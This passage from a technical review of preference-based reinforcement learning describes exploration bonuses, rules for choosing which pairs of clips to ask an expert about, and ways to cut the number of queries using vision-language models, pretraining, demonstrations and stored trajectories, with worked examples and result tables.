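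Ni and colleagues plotted where the arm went while it learned the lock task. After 200,000 steps, RUNE's arm showed no clear tendency to explore around the lock, whereas theirs had begun to concentrate there. SENIOR gives a bonus for places that appear often in the clips the expert preferred but that the agent has seldom visited:

g(p) = density of p in preferred clips / density of p in the agent's experience

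Here p is the position of the gripper. The algorithm rescales g to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks, and adds the result to the learned reward. Suppose the gripper has visited three places:

| Place | Density in preferred clips | Density in experience | Ratio | Rescaled bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lock | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Far corner | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
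| Starting position | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

State entropy would favour the far corner, because the gripper has visited it least. SENIOR favours the lock.

The method also selects clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions. Ni and colleagues added both parts to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net and tested them on six Meta-World tasks. A program gave 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. Average final success rose from 53% to 86% with PEBBLE and from 54% to 97% with Meta-Reward-Net. Meta-Reward-Net with RUNE's bonus reached 70%.

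In the ablation, exploration and clip selection each improved on Meta-Reward-Net in all six tasks when used alone, and combining them gave the most efficient learning. Exploration helped most in the handle-pressing task, while clip selection mattered most in the lock task. Because the headline figures reflect both parts together, they overstate the benefit of exploration alone.

Policies trained in the simulator also worked fairly well on a physical UR5 arm. The best SENIOR policy opened a real door in 85% of 20 attempts and a box in 90%, while no competing method exceeded 55% on either. These trials test how well the policies work with real objects and sensors, but not how well the method learns from human answers, because a program supplied the preferences in the simulator.

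The bonus depends only on the gripper's position, so it can't direct exploration towards gentle pushes if an expert prefers a gentle push to a violent one at the same spot. The preferred clips may also be only the better of two bad attempts, in which case the agent gets a bonus for returning to places that a good policy would avoid.

### Following the best trajectories so far

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, use preferred trajectories more directly. Their method, LOPE, keeps the eight trajectories that the expert ranks highest. After each ordinary policy update, it makes a second update that moves the policy towards visiting the same states as these eight. The distance between two trajectories A and B is

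average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

where "similarity" is a number that a standard formula assigns to each pair of states. The distance is zero if both trajectories visit the same states equally often. An agent that has once reached a distant room can therefore return there and explore further, even if it has received no reward for doing so.

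In one test, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure on a grid of 26 by 36 squares. It never found the treasure without the second update. With only that update, it found the treasure but learned slowly. In a maze for the Ant robot, PEBBLE never reached the goal, even with its initial exploration.

These comparisons need some caution because LOPE also receives the task's reward when the agent reaches the goal. The preferences came from rules about landmarks that the researchers chose, such as the key, the door and the corners of the maze, so they contained much of the route. LOPE also uses a lot of feedback. Ranking 20 new trajectories against the eight stored ones would take 160 comparisons in one round, although the number of new trajectories falls during training.

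### Several agents instead of one

When the agent follows the expert's early preferences too closely, its attempts become more alike as the policy gets better at maximising the learned reward, and the expert again has to compare near-identical clips. If she has seen only hops so far, Hopper may produce a hundred good hops and no flips.

PB2 trains three agents on one shared reward model. One of them, the *anchor*, maximises the learned reward alone. Each of the others maximises

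learned reward + λ × log q(i | s)

where q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, shown state s, assigns to agent i having produced it. If the network can't tell the three agents apart, q is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.10. If it recognises the agent with probability 0.9, the logarithm is −0.11. The agents therefore earn more by behaving distinctively, and the algorithm asks the expert to compare clips from different agents.

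An agent receives this bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't get the bonus for behavior the reward model scores poorly. After each round of answers, the other agents copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stops for about 5,000 steps so that they can adapt to the new reward.

Driss and colleagues also tried a population without the bonus, in which each agent followed its own reward network from an ensemble. The networks were so similar that the agents behaved much alike. The population did about as well as QPA, a single-agent method that asks about the agent's most recent behaviour. Disagreement between reward networks may therefore be a poor measure of uncertainty about the expert's preferences, which would also help explain RUNE's mixed results.

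The smallest and largest budgets in the two navigation tasks gave these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Simulated answers | PB2 | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE | Ensemble population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 | −321 |
| Open arena | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 | −116 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 | 107 |

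With the fewest answers, PB2 did best in the arena, though its lead had gone by ten answers, and it did worst in the maze. An example from the maze shows how the population can help. After four answers, PB2 and QPA had both learned to favour the upper left, which was a dead end. QPA kept going there, but by the twelfth answer one of PB2's agents had found a better path. Comparisons between this path and the other agents' attempts corrected the shared reward model.

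PB2 had the clearest advantage when the simulated expert couldn't tell similar clips apart. The expert chose at random whenever two returns differed by less than a fraction ε of the larger one, so with ε = 0.1 it chose at random between returns of 100 and 95. On four walking and running tasks, PB2 and QPA did about equally well with a perfect expert. But with ε = 0.1 and 100 answers, PB2 reached a return of about 750 on Walker, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

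Tests with a perfect simulated expert may therefore understate the value of varied clips. But a person's mistakes need not follow this rule either, since two clips can have similar returns and look quite different. When human trainers used PEBBLE to teach Hopper to backflip, the agent had explored first. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the training without exploration, so we can't tell from that trial how much exploration reduced the number of human answers needed.

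More variety wasn't always better. On Walker with 100 answers, PB2 worked best with λ between 0.1 and 0.25, and did worse with no bonus or with λ = 1. Three or four agents did better than two, but adding a fifth didn't help significantly, perhaps because each round of ten then included too few questions about each agent. Performance also fell when the agents stopped copying the anchor.

The 90% threshold has its own drawback, because it depends on the learned reward. If an agent discovers a backflip and the reward model scores it at half the value of a good hop, that agent loses its bonus and trains only on a reward that favours hopping. Unless the expert sees the backflip in time, the population may abandon it.

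## Which pairs should the expert be asked about?

A thousand recorded clips make 499,500 possible pairs, but most query budgets allow only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. The simplest approach is to pick pairs at random. *Active query selection* instead tries to pick the pairs whose answers will be most useful.

Algorithms rarely consider every pair. In the procedure that Lee and colleagues tested in B-Pref, the algorithm draws a batch of random pairs from the stored clips, scores each pair, and sends the expert the highest-scoring ones. Most of the research is about how to compute the score.

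### Five rules for choosing

*Uniform sampling* picks every pair with equal probability, without scoring them. The other rules depend on the algorithm's remaining uncertainty, so they usually need several reward models that fit the expert's answers so far, such as an ensemble or samples from a posterior. For clips A and B, each model gives a probability pᵢ that the expert prefers A, and p̄ is the average of the pᵢ.

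*Predictive entropy* measures how hard her answer is to predict:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

It is 1 bit when p̄ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p̄ approaches 0 or 1.

*Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of the pᵢ. It is high when some models predict that the expert will pick A and others predict B.

*Volume removal* chooses a pair for which either answer would remove a lot of the probability held by the models. If the expert picks A, the algorithm multiplies each model's probability by its pᵢ, which removes a share 1 − p̄ of the total before rescaling. If she picks B, the share removed is p̄. The rule chooses the pair for which the smaller of these two shares is largest.

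*Information gain* is

H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is how unpredictable the expert's answer would still be if the correct model were known. The difference is how much her answer is expected to reveal about the models.

Suppose three equally likely reward models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the expert will pick trajectory A. Their average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The entropies of the three predictions are 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which average 0.65, so the information gain is about 0.35 bits. If the expert picks A, the models' probabilities change from a third each to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. If all three models predict 0.5, the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but the information gain is zero because either answer leaves each model's probability at a third.

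| Predictions of the three models | Predictive entropy | Standard deviation | Least volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99, 0.79, 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Entropy and volume removal give the first three rows the same score because both depend only on the average prediction. Volume removal works well if the expert never makes mistakes. Every prediction is then 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 means that half the models are wrong and her answer will eliminate them. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, two identical clips get the highest possible score.

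Disagreement gives the second row a score of zero, as it should, but it can't separate the last two rows. Information gain rates the last row nearly twice as high as the third. A model that predicts 0.99 becomes very improbable if the expert picks B, so her answer may settle more. (The 2012 rule of expected belief change follows similar reasoning, with policies in place of reward models.)

All these scores rate each pair separately, so the ten highest-scoring pairs may be nearly the same. *Coverage-based sampling* chooses a varied set, so that every candidate pair is close to at least one chosen pair. A hybrid rule first keeps the most uncertain pairs and then picks a varied set from them.

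### When the expert can't answer

Entropy is highest for pairs where the models predict a probability of 0.5, including pairs of clips that look almost the same. Information gain is lower for such pairs, but the reward models predict a hard choice only when the summed rewards are close. People can also find a choice hard because a clip is confusing, or because each clip is good in a different way.

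Suppose Hopper turns all the way over and lands on its head in one clip, and hops neatly in the other. The three models might predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the pair scores well on every rule. But the expert may have no settled view of whether a botched flip is better than a good hop, and the algorithm would still treat her answer as providing 0.35 bits of information.

Lee and colleagues studied a milder form of this problem with a simulated expert that called a tie whenever the summed rewards of two clips were close. On the Quadruped task, with 2,000 queries, choosing pairs by entropy or disagreement led to more ties than the other rules did, but the resulting policies earned higher returns. Ties still help to train the reward model. PEBBLE did better on Quadruped when the simulated expert could call ties, or skip pairs in which both clips were poor, than when it always named the better clip.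 But a program gave these answers, so they don't show how people would cope with a long run of hard questions.

### When the policy doesn't need the answer

An answer can also improve the reward model without helping the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot trying to pick up blocks. If the expert's comparisons are about not harming people, the robot learns something true about her preferences but still can't pick up a block.

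The same thing can happen with Hopper. The buffer keeps clips from throughout training, so when Hopper can finally hop, many of the clips still show it twitching on the floor. The reward models may disagree about which of two such clips is better, and a rule that selects pairs by disagreement will then send those pairs to the expert. The expert's answers mostly correct the rewards for states that Hopper no longer visits.

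Hu and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10 square as fast as possible. They trained PEBBLE with uniform sampling and with ensemble disagreement, and both rules often chose clips from places the current policy rarely went. In a third version, they asked only about recent clips, and the agent learned much faster. The reward learned in this version differed from the true reward, but it discouraged detours more strictly, which Hu and colleagues think made it a better guide for the agent.

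Their method, QPA, makes two changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws pairs only from the most recent trajectories. In existing code, this just means making the buffer of candidate clips smaller.
2. It trains the policy on a mixture of experience from the whole buffer and recent experience, so the policy practises more in the situations the expert has just judged.

Hu and colleagues tested the policies on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, and report that QPA needed substantially fewer answers and environment steps than the methods it modified. On the walking tasks, performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer instead of the recent trajectories. This is good evidence that recency itself helped, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

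The argument doesn't fully explain why clever selection so often fails to beat random selection, since uniform sampling from the whole buffer is misaligned too. It better explains why a more accurate reward model may not lead to a better policy. Asking only about recent behaviour also has a drawback when the policy is stuck. In the maze test against PB2, for example, QPA's queries could only cover its policy's repeated trips into a dead end.

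### Does selection beat chance?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs on which an ensemble of three networks disagreed most. On some tasks, the resulting policies did worse than policies trained on randomly chosen pairs. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information from each query. Using only three networks also made the estimate of disagreement rough.

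B-Pref gives a more favourable result. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE on Quadruped ten times with each rule and compared the true returns of the policies. Disagreement and entropy both did better than uniform sampling, while coverage-based sampling did no better and took longer to compute. These results concern policy quality, but they come from one task with simulated experts, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

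Both studies relied on rough measures of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested whether a better measure would make selection more useful. Information gain needs many plausible reward models, and training a hundred neural networks after every answer would be slow. Their method, PreferenceEKF, makes it cheap to draw new ones:

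1. It trains one reward network on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. It finds the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differ. A list of 200 numbers, one per direction, then describes a complete reward network.
3. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over these numbers. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, shifts and narrows the distribution.
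4. It draws 100 reward networks from the distribution and uses them to find the pair with the highest information gain.

The network has more than 4,000 weights, so a table of how they all vary together would have over 16 million entries. Using 200 numbers in place of the weights reduces the table to 40,000 entries. PreferenceEKF also processes each answer only once, whereas the other methods reprocess all the earlier answers every time. In the active tests, it took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for the slowest method.

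Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 sets of recordings, covering walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. A program that made occasional mistakes answered 60 queries, which the algorithm chose from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The score was the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answers on 3,000 other pairs. The table shows how much choosing queries by information gain, rather than at random, improved this score, averaged over the course of learning.

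| Way of representing uncertainty | Improvement over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random walk over the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

Choosing queries actively clearly improved the ensemble but hardly helped PreferenceEKF, whose gain wasn't statistically significant. With active queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Without its small gain from active selection, it would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active queries, so how the model learned from the answers mattered more than how the queries were chosen. Some of this lead existed before the 60 queries began, when PreferenceEKF often already predicted better.

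The results were worse when PreferenceEKF chose queries by disagreement or entropy, which did no better overall than random choice. Disagreement did much worse than random on two tasks, a large maze and recordings of a person twirling the pen through the robot hand. This may be because Zhou and Biyik define disagreement by which clip each model favours, not how strongly. Models that predict 0.51 and 0.49 then count as disagreeing as much as models that predict 0.99 and 0.01, so the rule may select near-ties.

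Zhou and Biyik also tried answers from a crowd of real people. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent.

All these scores measure reward accuracy. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies with the learned rewards, the policies performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward. They matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. This may be because the policies learned from fixed recordings. Zhou and Biyik point out that if the recordings show only expert behaviour, the learning algorithm can largely ignore the reward and imitate the expert. An agent that explores might benefit more from an accurate reward model, but this experiment didn't include one.

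### Settling which reply is better

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they collect comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels it takes to predict the preferred reply correctly for every pair in a fixed set. They assume that the difference in score between two replies is a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is exactly tied.

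Many existing methods try to estimate all the differences precisely, so they tend to ask about pairs with wide confidence intervals. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide interval doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero. An estimated difference of 3 ± 2 is imprecise, but the first reply is almost certainly better. An estimate of 0.2 ± 0.8 is more precise and yet leaves the winner in doubt. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

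width of the interval on each side − size of the estimated difference

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the rule asks about the second.

They show how large the saving can be with d pairs that have no features in common. The true difference is 1 for all but one pair and a small number ε for the last. A rule that uses only interval widths needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one requires. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

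In this example, the only way to settle the last pair is to ask about it repeatedly. A crowd of annotators could provide independent answers, but one person would probably give the same answer each time. With real data, pairs usually share features, so answers about one pair help settle others.

Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference data and artificial data. They measured the reward model's accuracy and used the model to pick the best of several replies. They say they don't yet know how much this improves a language model trained with the reward.

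It is also unclear whether a robot needs this kind of accuracy. If two ways of hopping are almost equally good, a policy that picks the worse one performs almost as well. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that also ranks the second-best and third-best replies correctly, which is a stricter goal than finding a good policy.

### Building a pair instead of picking one

A rule for selecting pairs is limited by the trajectories it can choose from. For example, if all of a delivery robot's recorded routes run over grass, comparing them won't reveal how the user feels about asphalt. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates new trajectories for each question and also changes their setting.

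CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the length of a route and the distance it covers on each surface. It keeps a posterior over the weights and builds a question as follows:

1. Choose a setting, for example by changing the surfaces of some roads on a simulated map.
2. Sample many sets of weights from the posterior and keep a few that differ widely.
3. For each set, work out the trajectory that would be best if those weights were the true ones.
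4. Find the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.
5. Repeat with other settings, guided by a search method that learns which ones give informative pairs, and show the user the best pair found.

Suppose one set of weights penalises asphalt and another penalises only distance. If the shortest route is paved with brick, the best route is the same under both, so there are no two routes to compare. If CRED changes part of that route to asphalt, the first set of weights leads to a detour and the second doesn't, so the user's choice will distinguish between the two sets. CRED is also less likely to ask about irrelevant behaviour, because each trajectory is what the robot would do under some plausible reward.

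In simulations with ten artificial users, the correlation between the learned reward and the true reward reached 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot arm on a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivery routes. Tung and colleagues found that removing either of the method's two parts made the reward less accurate or slower to learn.

They then recruited 25 people, who answered six queries per task from each of three methods. One baseline also used information gain, but chose from random trajectories in random settings. The other followed the best current estimate of the reward, with some random exploration, in a fixed setting. The table gives the median results.

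| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and settings | Best current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the intended reward, routes | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The differences between CRED and each rival method were statistically significant, except for its lead in accuracy over random trajectories on the table task. CRED's questions were more informative and easier to answer, so these two aims don't have to conflict. However, the participants were following instructions to keep the arm away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The study measured how well CRED recovered a reward whose four or five weights the researchers had chosen, and it didn't score the resulting policies.

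*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has already seen a person demonstrate the task. People can't attend to everything at once, so demonstrations teach some features well and others badly. Someone moving a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee might keep it clear of the laptop but forget about its distance from herself. If the arm happens to pass close to her in most demonstrations, the robot may conclude that she likes it there. A standard method then has to use its first few questions to correct this mistake.

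Merker and colleagues build on an earlier method for detecting which features a person neglected, and adjust the robot's starting beliefs before it asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing pairs by information gain favours those that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

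The test used the learned reward to rank a fixed set of trajectories, then averaged the true reward of the top 20. This score is closer to policy quality than a correlation between rewards, but it doesn't involve training a policy. In simulation, the adjusted beliefs improved the score over standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. They also did better than a method that kept the original beliefs and chose questions specifically to learn about the neglected features, so correcting the robot's beliefs helped more than changing the rule for choosing questions.

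Twelve people then took part in a study of the coffee task, answering ten questions for each of two neglected features. The adjusted beliefs and the explanations each improved the score significantly, and they worked better together. The researchers told the participants the goals and gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features, which a robot in actual use would have to infer.

Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but they didn't significantly prefer having one. One wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another liked balancing the features herself. A related problem arose in simulations when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature. The explanations helped at first, but the score declined as the questions went on. If the expert judges each pair only by the mug's distance from her, the robot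 can't learn from her answers how much spilled coffee she would accept to keep the mug at the distance she prefers.

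## How can other data reduce the number of questions?

Well-chosen questions make each answer more informative. An agent can also get some of the same information from clips nobody has judged, models trained on other data, earlier tasks, demonstrations or old recordings. Each source requires an assumption about how its data relate to what the expert wants, and each uses resources that the query budget doesn't include.

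### Letting the reward model answer

*SURF* (2022) trains the reward model partly on its own predictions. The algorithm takes a pair of clips the expert hasn't seen, and if the reward model predicts with enough confidence which one she would prefer, the algorithm records that prediction as if it were her answer. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

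Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 5 over one clip and 1 over another. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred. If the algorithm accepts predictions above 0.95, it adds the pair to the training data with the first clip labeled as preferred. The new label changes the predicted rewards very little because it matches the prediction, but the algorithm can add thousands of such labels without taking any of the expert's time.

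These labels contain no new information about the expert, so the method depends on confident predictions usually being right. If the model has wrongly learned to reward drifting left along with flipping, training on its own confident labels will strengthen the mistake.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, ROVED, with SURF and PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks. When feedback was limited, SURF did moderately better than PEBBLE but worse than ROVED, which gets its extra labels from a model trained on other data.

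### Letting a vision-language model answer first

ROVED uses a *vision-language embedding model*, which converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that an image and a sentence describing it get similar lists. Given the sentence "open the door", ROVED scores each frame of two clips by its similarity to the sentence, adds up each clip's scores, and labels the clip with the higher total "preferred". This takes less than a hundredth of a second.

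The labels are too unreliable to use alone. Policies trained only on the embedding model's rewards had no meaningful success. ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model by calculating −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to that label. It then does one of three things:

- If −ln p is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label. The threshold is lenient at first and becomes stricter during training.
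- If −ln p is above 6.9, which means that p is below 0.001, it assumes the label is wrong and reverses it.
- If −ln p is in between, the pair becomes a candidate for the expert, who sees at most 32 pairs from each batch of 128.

For example, with a lower threshold of 2, ROVED would keep a label with p = 0.6 and might ask the expert about a label with p = 0.05.

The expert's answers train the reward model and adjust a few extra layers on top of the embedding model. These layers also learn to predict the robot's action from two successive frames, which helps them keep working as the robot's behaviour changes. When Ghosh and colleagues left out either the adjustment or the action prediction, the success rate rose at first and later fell.

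They tested ROVED on eight robot-arm tasks. On most of them, it matched or beat PEBBLE's success rate with half as many expert answers. It needed about 64% fewer answers for pressing a button, 67% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. However, they chose the number of answers for each task based on the fewest with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time, so matching PEBBLE doesn't always mean mastering the task.

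Asking about randomly chosen pairs also gave reasonable results, but asking about the uncertain pairs gave better ones. The reduction in questions therefore comes partly from the extra labels and partly from choosing which pairs to ask about.

ROVED also needs camera images, a written description of the task and a pretrained model. The expert has to answer 250 questions before the filtering starts. Each reward model trained on 30,000 labels, and the embedding model supplied the ones the expert didn't.

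The ROVED paper reports no tests with people. In one experiment, the "expert" was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model that took about five seconds per answer. ROVED did as well with 10,000 of Gemini's answers as an earlier method did with 20,000, which saves about 14 hours of waiting. The result shows that ROVED can save computing time, but not that the robot did what a person would want.

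The filter can only detect disagreement between the two models. Suppose the expert wants the robot to open the door gently. The sentence "open the door" fits a picture of an open door equally well whether the robot eased it open or wrenched it. A clip in which the door opens sooner contains more frames of an open door, so the embedding model may score wrenching higher. If the reward model learns the same ranking from these labels, the expert will never see the pairs where their answers would correct both models.

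Ghosh and colleagues also took an embedding model adapted to one task and reused it on a related one, such as opening a drawer after opening a door. ROVED then matched PEBBLE with 75% to 90% fewer expert answers on the second task. These percentages exclude the expert's answers on the first task.

### Starting from related tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reuse the reward model itself. Their method looks for starting weights from which a reward model can learn a new task quickly:

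1. Collect comparisons for a set of earlier tasks.
2. For each task, take a small training step from the shared starting weights, using that task's comparisons.
3. Measure how well each adjusted model predicts the comparisons for its task, and change the starting weights so that the adjusted models do better.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.

The starting weights only have to be a few training steps away from a good reward for each task, without describing a good reward for any of them. The rewards for opening a drawer and closing a window are both higher when the hand moves to the handle, so the expert's answers for a new task may only have to establish where the handle should go next.

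After every round of questions, the algorithm goes back to the starting weights and adapts them to all the answers so far. Continuing from the previous round's weights did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh trained the starting weights on ten robot-arm tasks and tested them on six others. A program answered the questions, from 200 for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping. This was about a twentieth as many as PEBBLE had used, yet the robot succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks.

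The ten earlier tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. The six new tasks used 4,900 answers, about 93,000 fewer than if they had needed twenty times as many. If people had supplied the earlier labels, it would take nearly 100 new tasks at this rate to save as many answers as the earlier tasks used.

A program produced the labels from known reward functions, using recordings of scripted policies that could already do the ten tasks. Producing them therefore required ten reward functions and ten working policies. A laboratory with many solved tasks may already have these, but someone training a first robot won't. Hejna and Sadigh suggest replacing the reward functions with a rule that ranks the behaviour of a task's own policy above that of policies for other tasks.

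The questions were few enough for a person to answer. A trainer who knew the methods gave 64 answers for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Many questions chosen by ensemble disagreement had shown her two clips that looked identical, so Hejna and Sadigh let her skip questions and chose half of the questions at random. In a separate test, four people each gave 48 answers to teach a two-jointed arm to reach a hidden target. The pretrained model beat PEBBLE for all four, but performance declined when fewer than 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

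Hejna and Sadigh trained policies in simulation, with a program answering the comparison questions, and then tested them on a physical robot arm. The policies stopped about 6 centimetres from their target on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh counted only distances of 2.5 centimetres or less as success.

The door task also shows how earlier tasks can bias the result. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, which is probably why PEBBLE made some progress there. The pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this as a case of pretraining restricting the reward model too much. Someone who dislikes slammed doors might welcome that bias, but it came from the earlier tasks, not from her answers. For a task very unlike the earlier ones, Hejna and Sadigh would expect a reward model trained from scratch to do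 better.

### Narrowing the search with demonstrations

Demonstrations can rule out most policies before the expert compares any trajectories. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts with *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, then keeps only the policies that behave similarly to the cloned one.

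It measures similarity with the Hellinger distance between the trajectories that two policies tend to produce:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(P(τ) Q(τ)))

Here P(τ) and Q(τ) are the two policies' probabilities of producing trajectory τ, and the sum is over all possible trajectories. The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same trajectory.

Suppose a robot faces a single fork and the cloned policy goes left 90% of the time. A policy that goes left 80% of the time is at a distance of 0.10 from the cloned policy, and one that goes left 10% of the time is at 0.63. With a cut-off of 0.3, the algorithm keeps the first and discards the second. In theory, the cut-off can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations halves it.

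The expert then compares trajectories from pairs of the remaining policies. BRIDGE picks the pair with the most uncertainty, both about her preferences and about how the world responds to actions. After each answer, it removes any policy that another one beats by more than the remaining uncertainty. The method assumes that her preferences are a weighted sum of known features, so her answers only have to determine the weights.

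Macuglia and colleagues tested on a small grid how much the demonstrations narrow the search, and replaced some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. The table gives the percentage of candidate policies left before the first question.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
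| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

Ten demonstrations ruled out almost no policies in this test. When a fifth of the actions were random, even a thousand demonstrations ruled out less than 5% of the policies. Random mistakes therefore make the demonstrations mostly useless, and the expert's answers have to rule out the remaining policies.

Consistent mistakes are probably more dangerous. If the demonstrator always takes a detour because the robot is hard to steer, the cloned policy will copy the detour, and more demonstrations will narrow the search around it. The shorter route may then fall outside the cut-off, and comparisons can't recover it. Macuglia and colleagues didn't test this, and their theory assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy. But they found that performance on a simulated arm got worse when they made the cut-off so small that it excluded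 the best candidates.

In four simulated tasks, with 2 to 30 demonstrations each, BRIDGE lost less return during learning than either cloning or preference queries alone. It also has a proven regret bound that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. But these results don't show how many fewer answers BRIDGE would need than learning from scratch. In the two robot tasks, the candidate policies were copies of the cloned policy with random noise added to the weights. The method without demonstrations seems to have searched the same pool, so it would also have benefited from the demonstrations.

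The robot tasks also used ten simulated answers per round, all about the same pair of policies, so 200 rounds would take 2,000 answers. The demonstrations came from agents that the researchers had already trained on the true reward.

### Finding useful pairs in old recordings

Stored trajectories can replace new interaction entirely. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions from a fixed set of stored trajectories and then trains a policy on the same set. Its main tests used only ten answers per task, and a program supplied them.

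As with QPA, the aim is to get answers that help the policy and not only the reward model. Reward models may disagree about two actions that a good policy would avoid anyway, so OPRIDE looks for disagreement about value, meaning the estimated return that follows, and not about reward. It trains two reward models on the answers so far, learns a value function from each, and picks the clips A and B with the largest

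|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

For example, take these three clips:

| Clip | V₁ | V₂ | V₁ − V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The pair A and B scores 9 because the first value function values A above B by 6 and the second values B above A by 3. The expert's answer will be evidence against one of them. The pair A and C scores 0 because both functions value A above C by 1. The answer wouldn't help to choose between the functions, even though they disagree strongly about the value of each clip.

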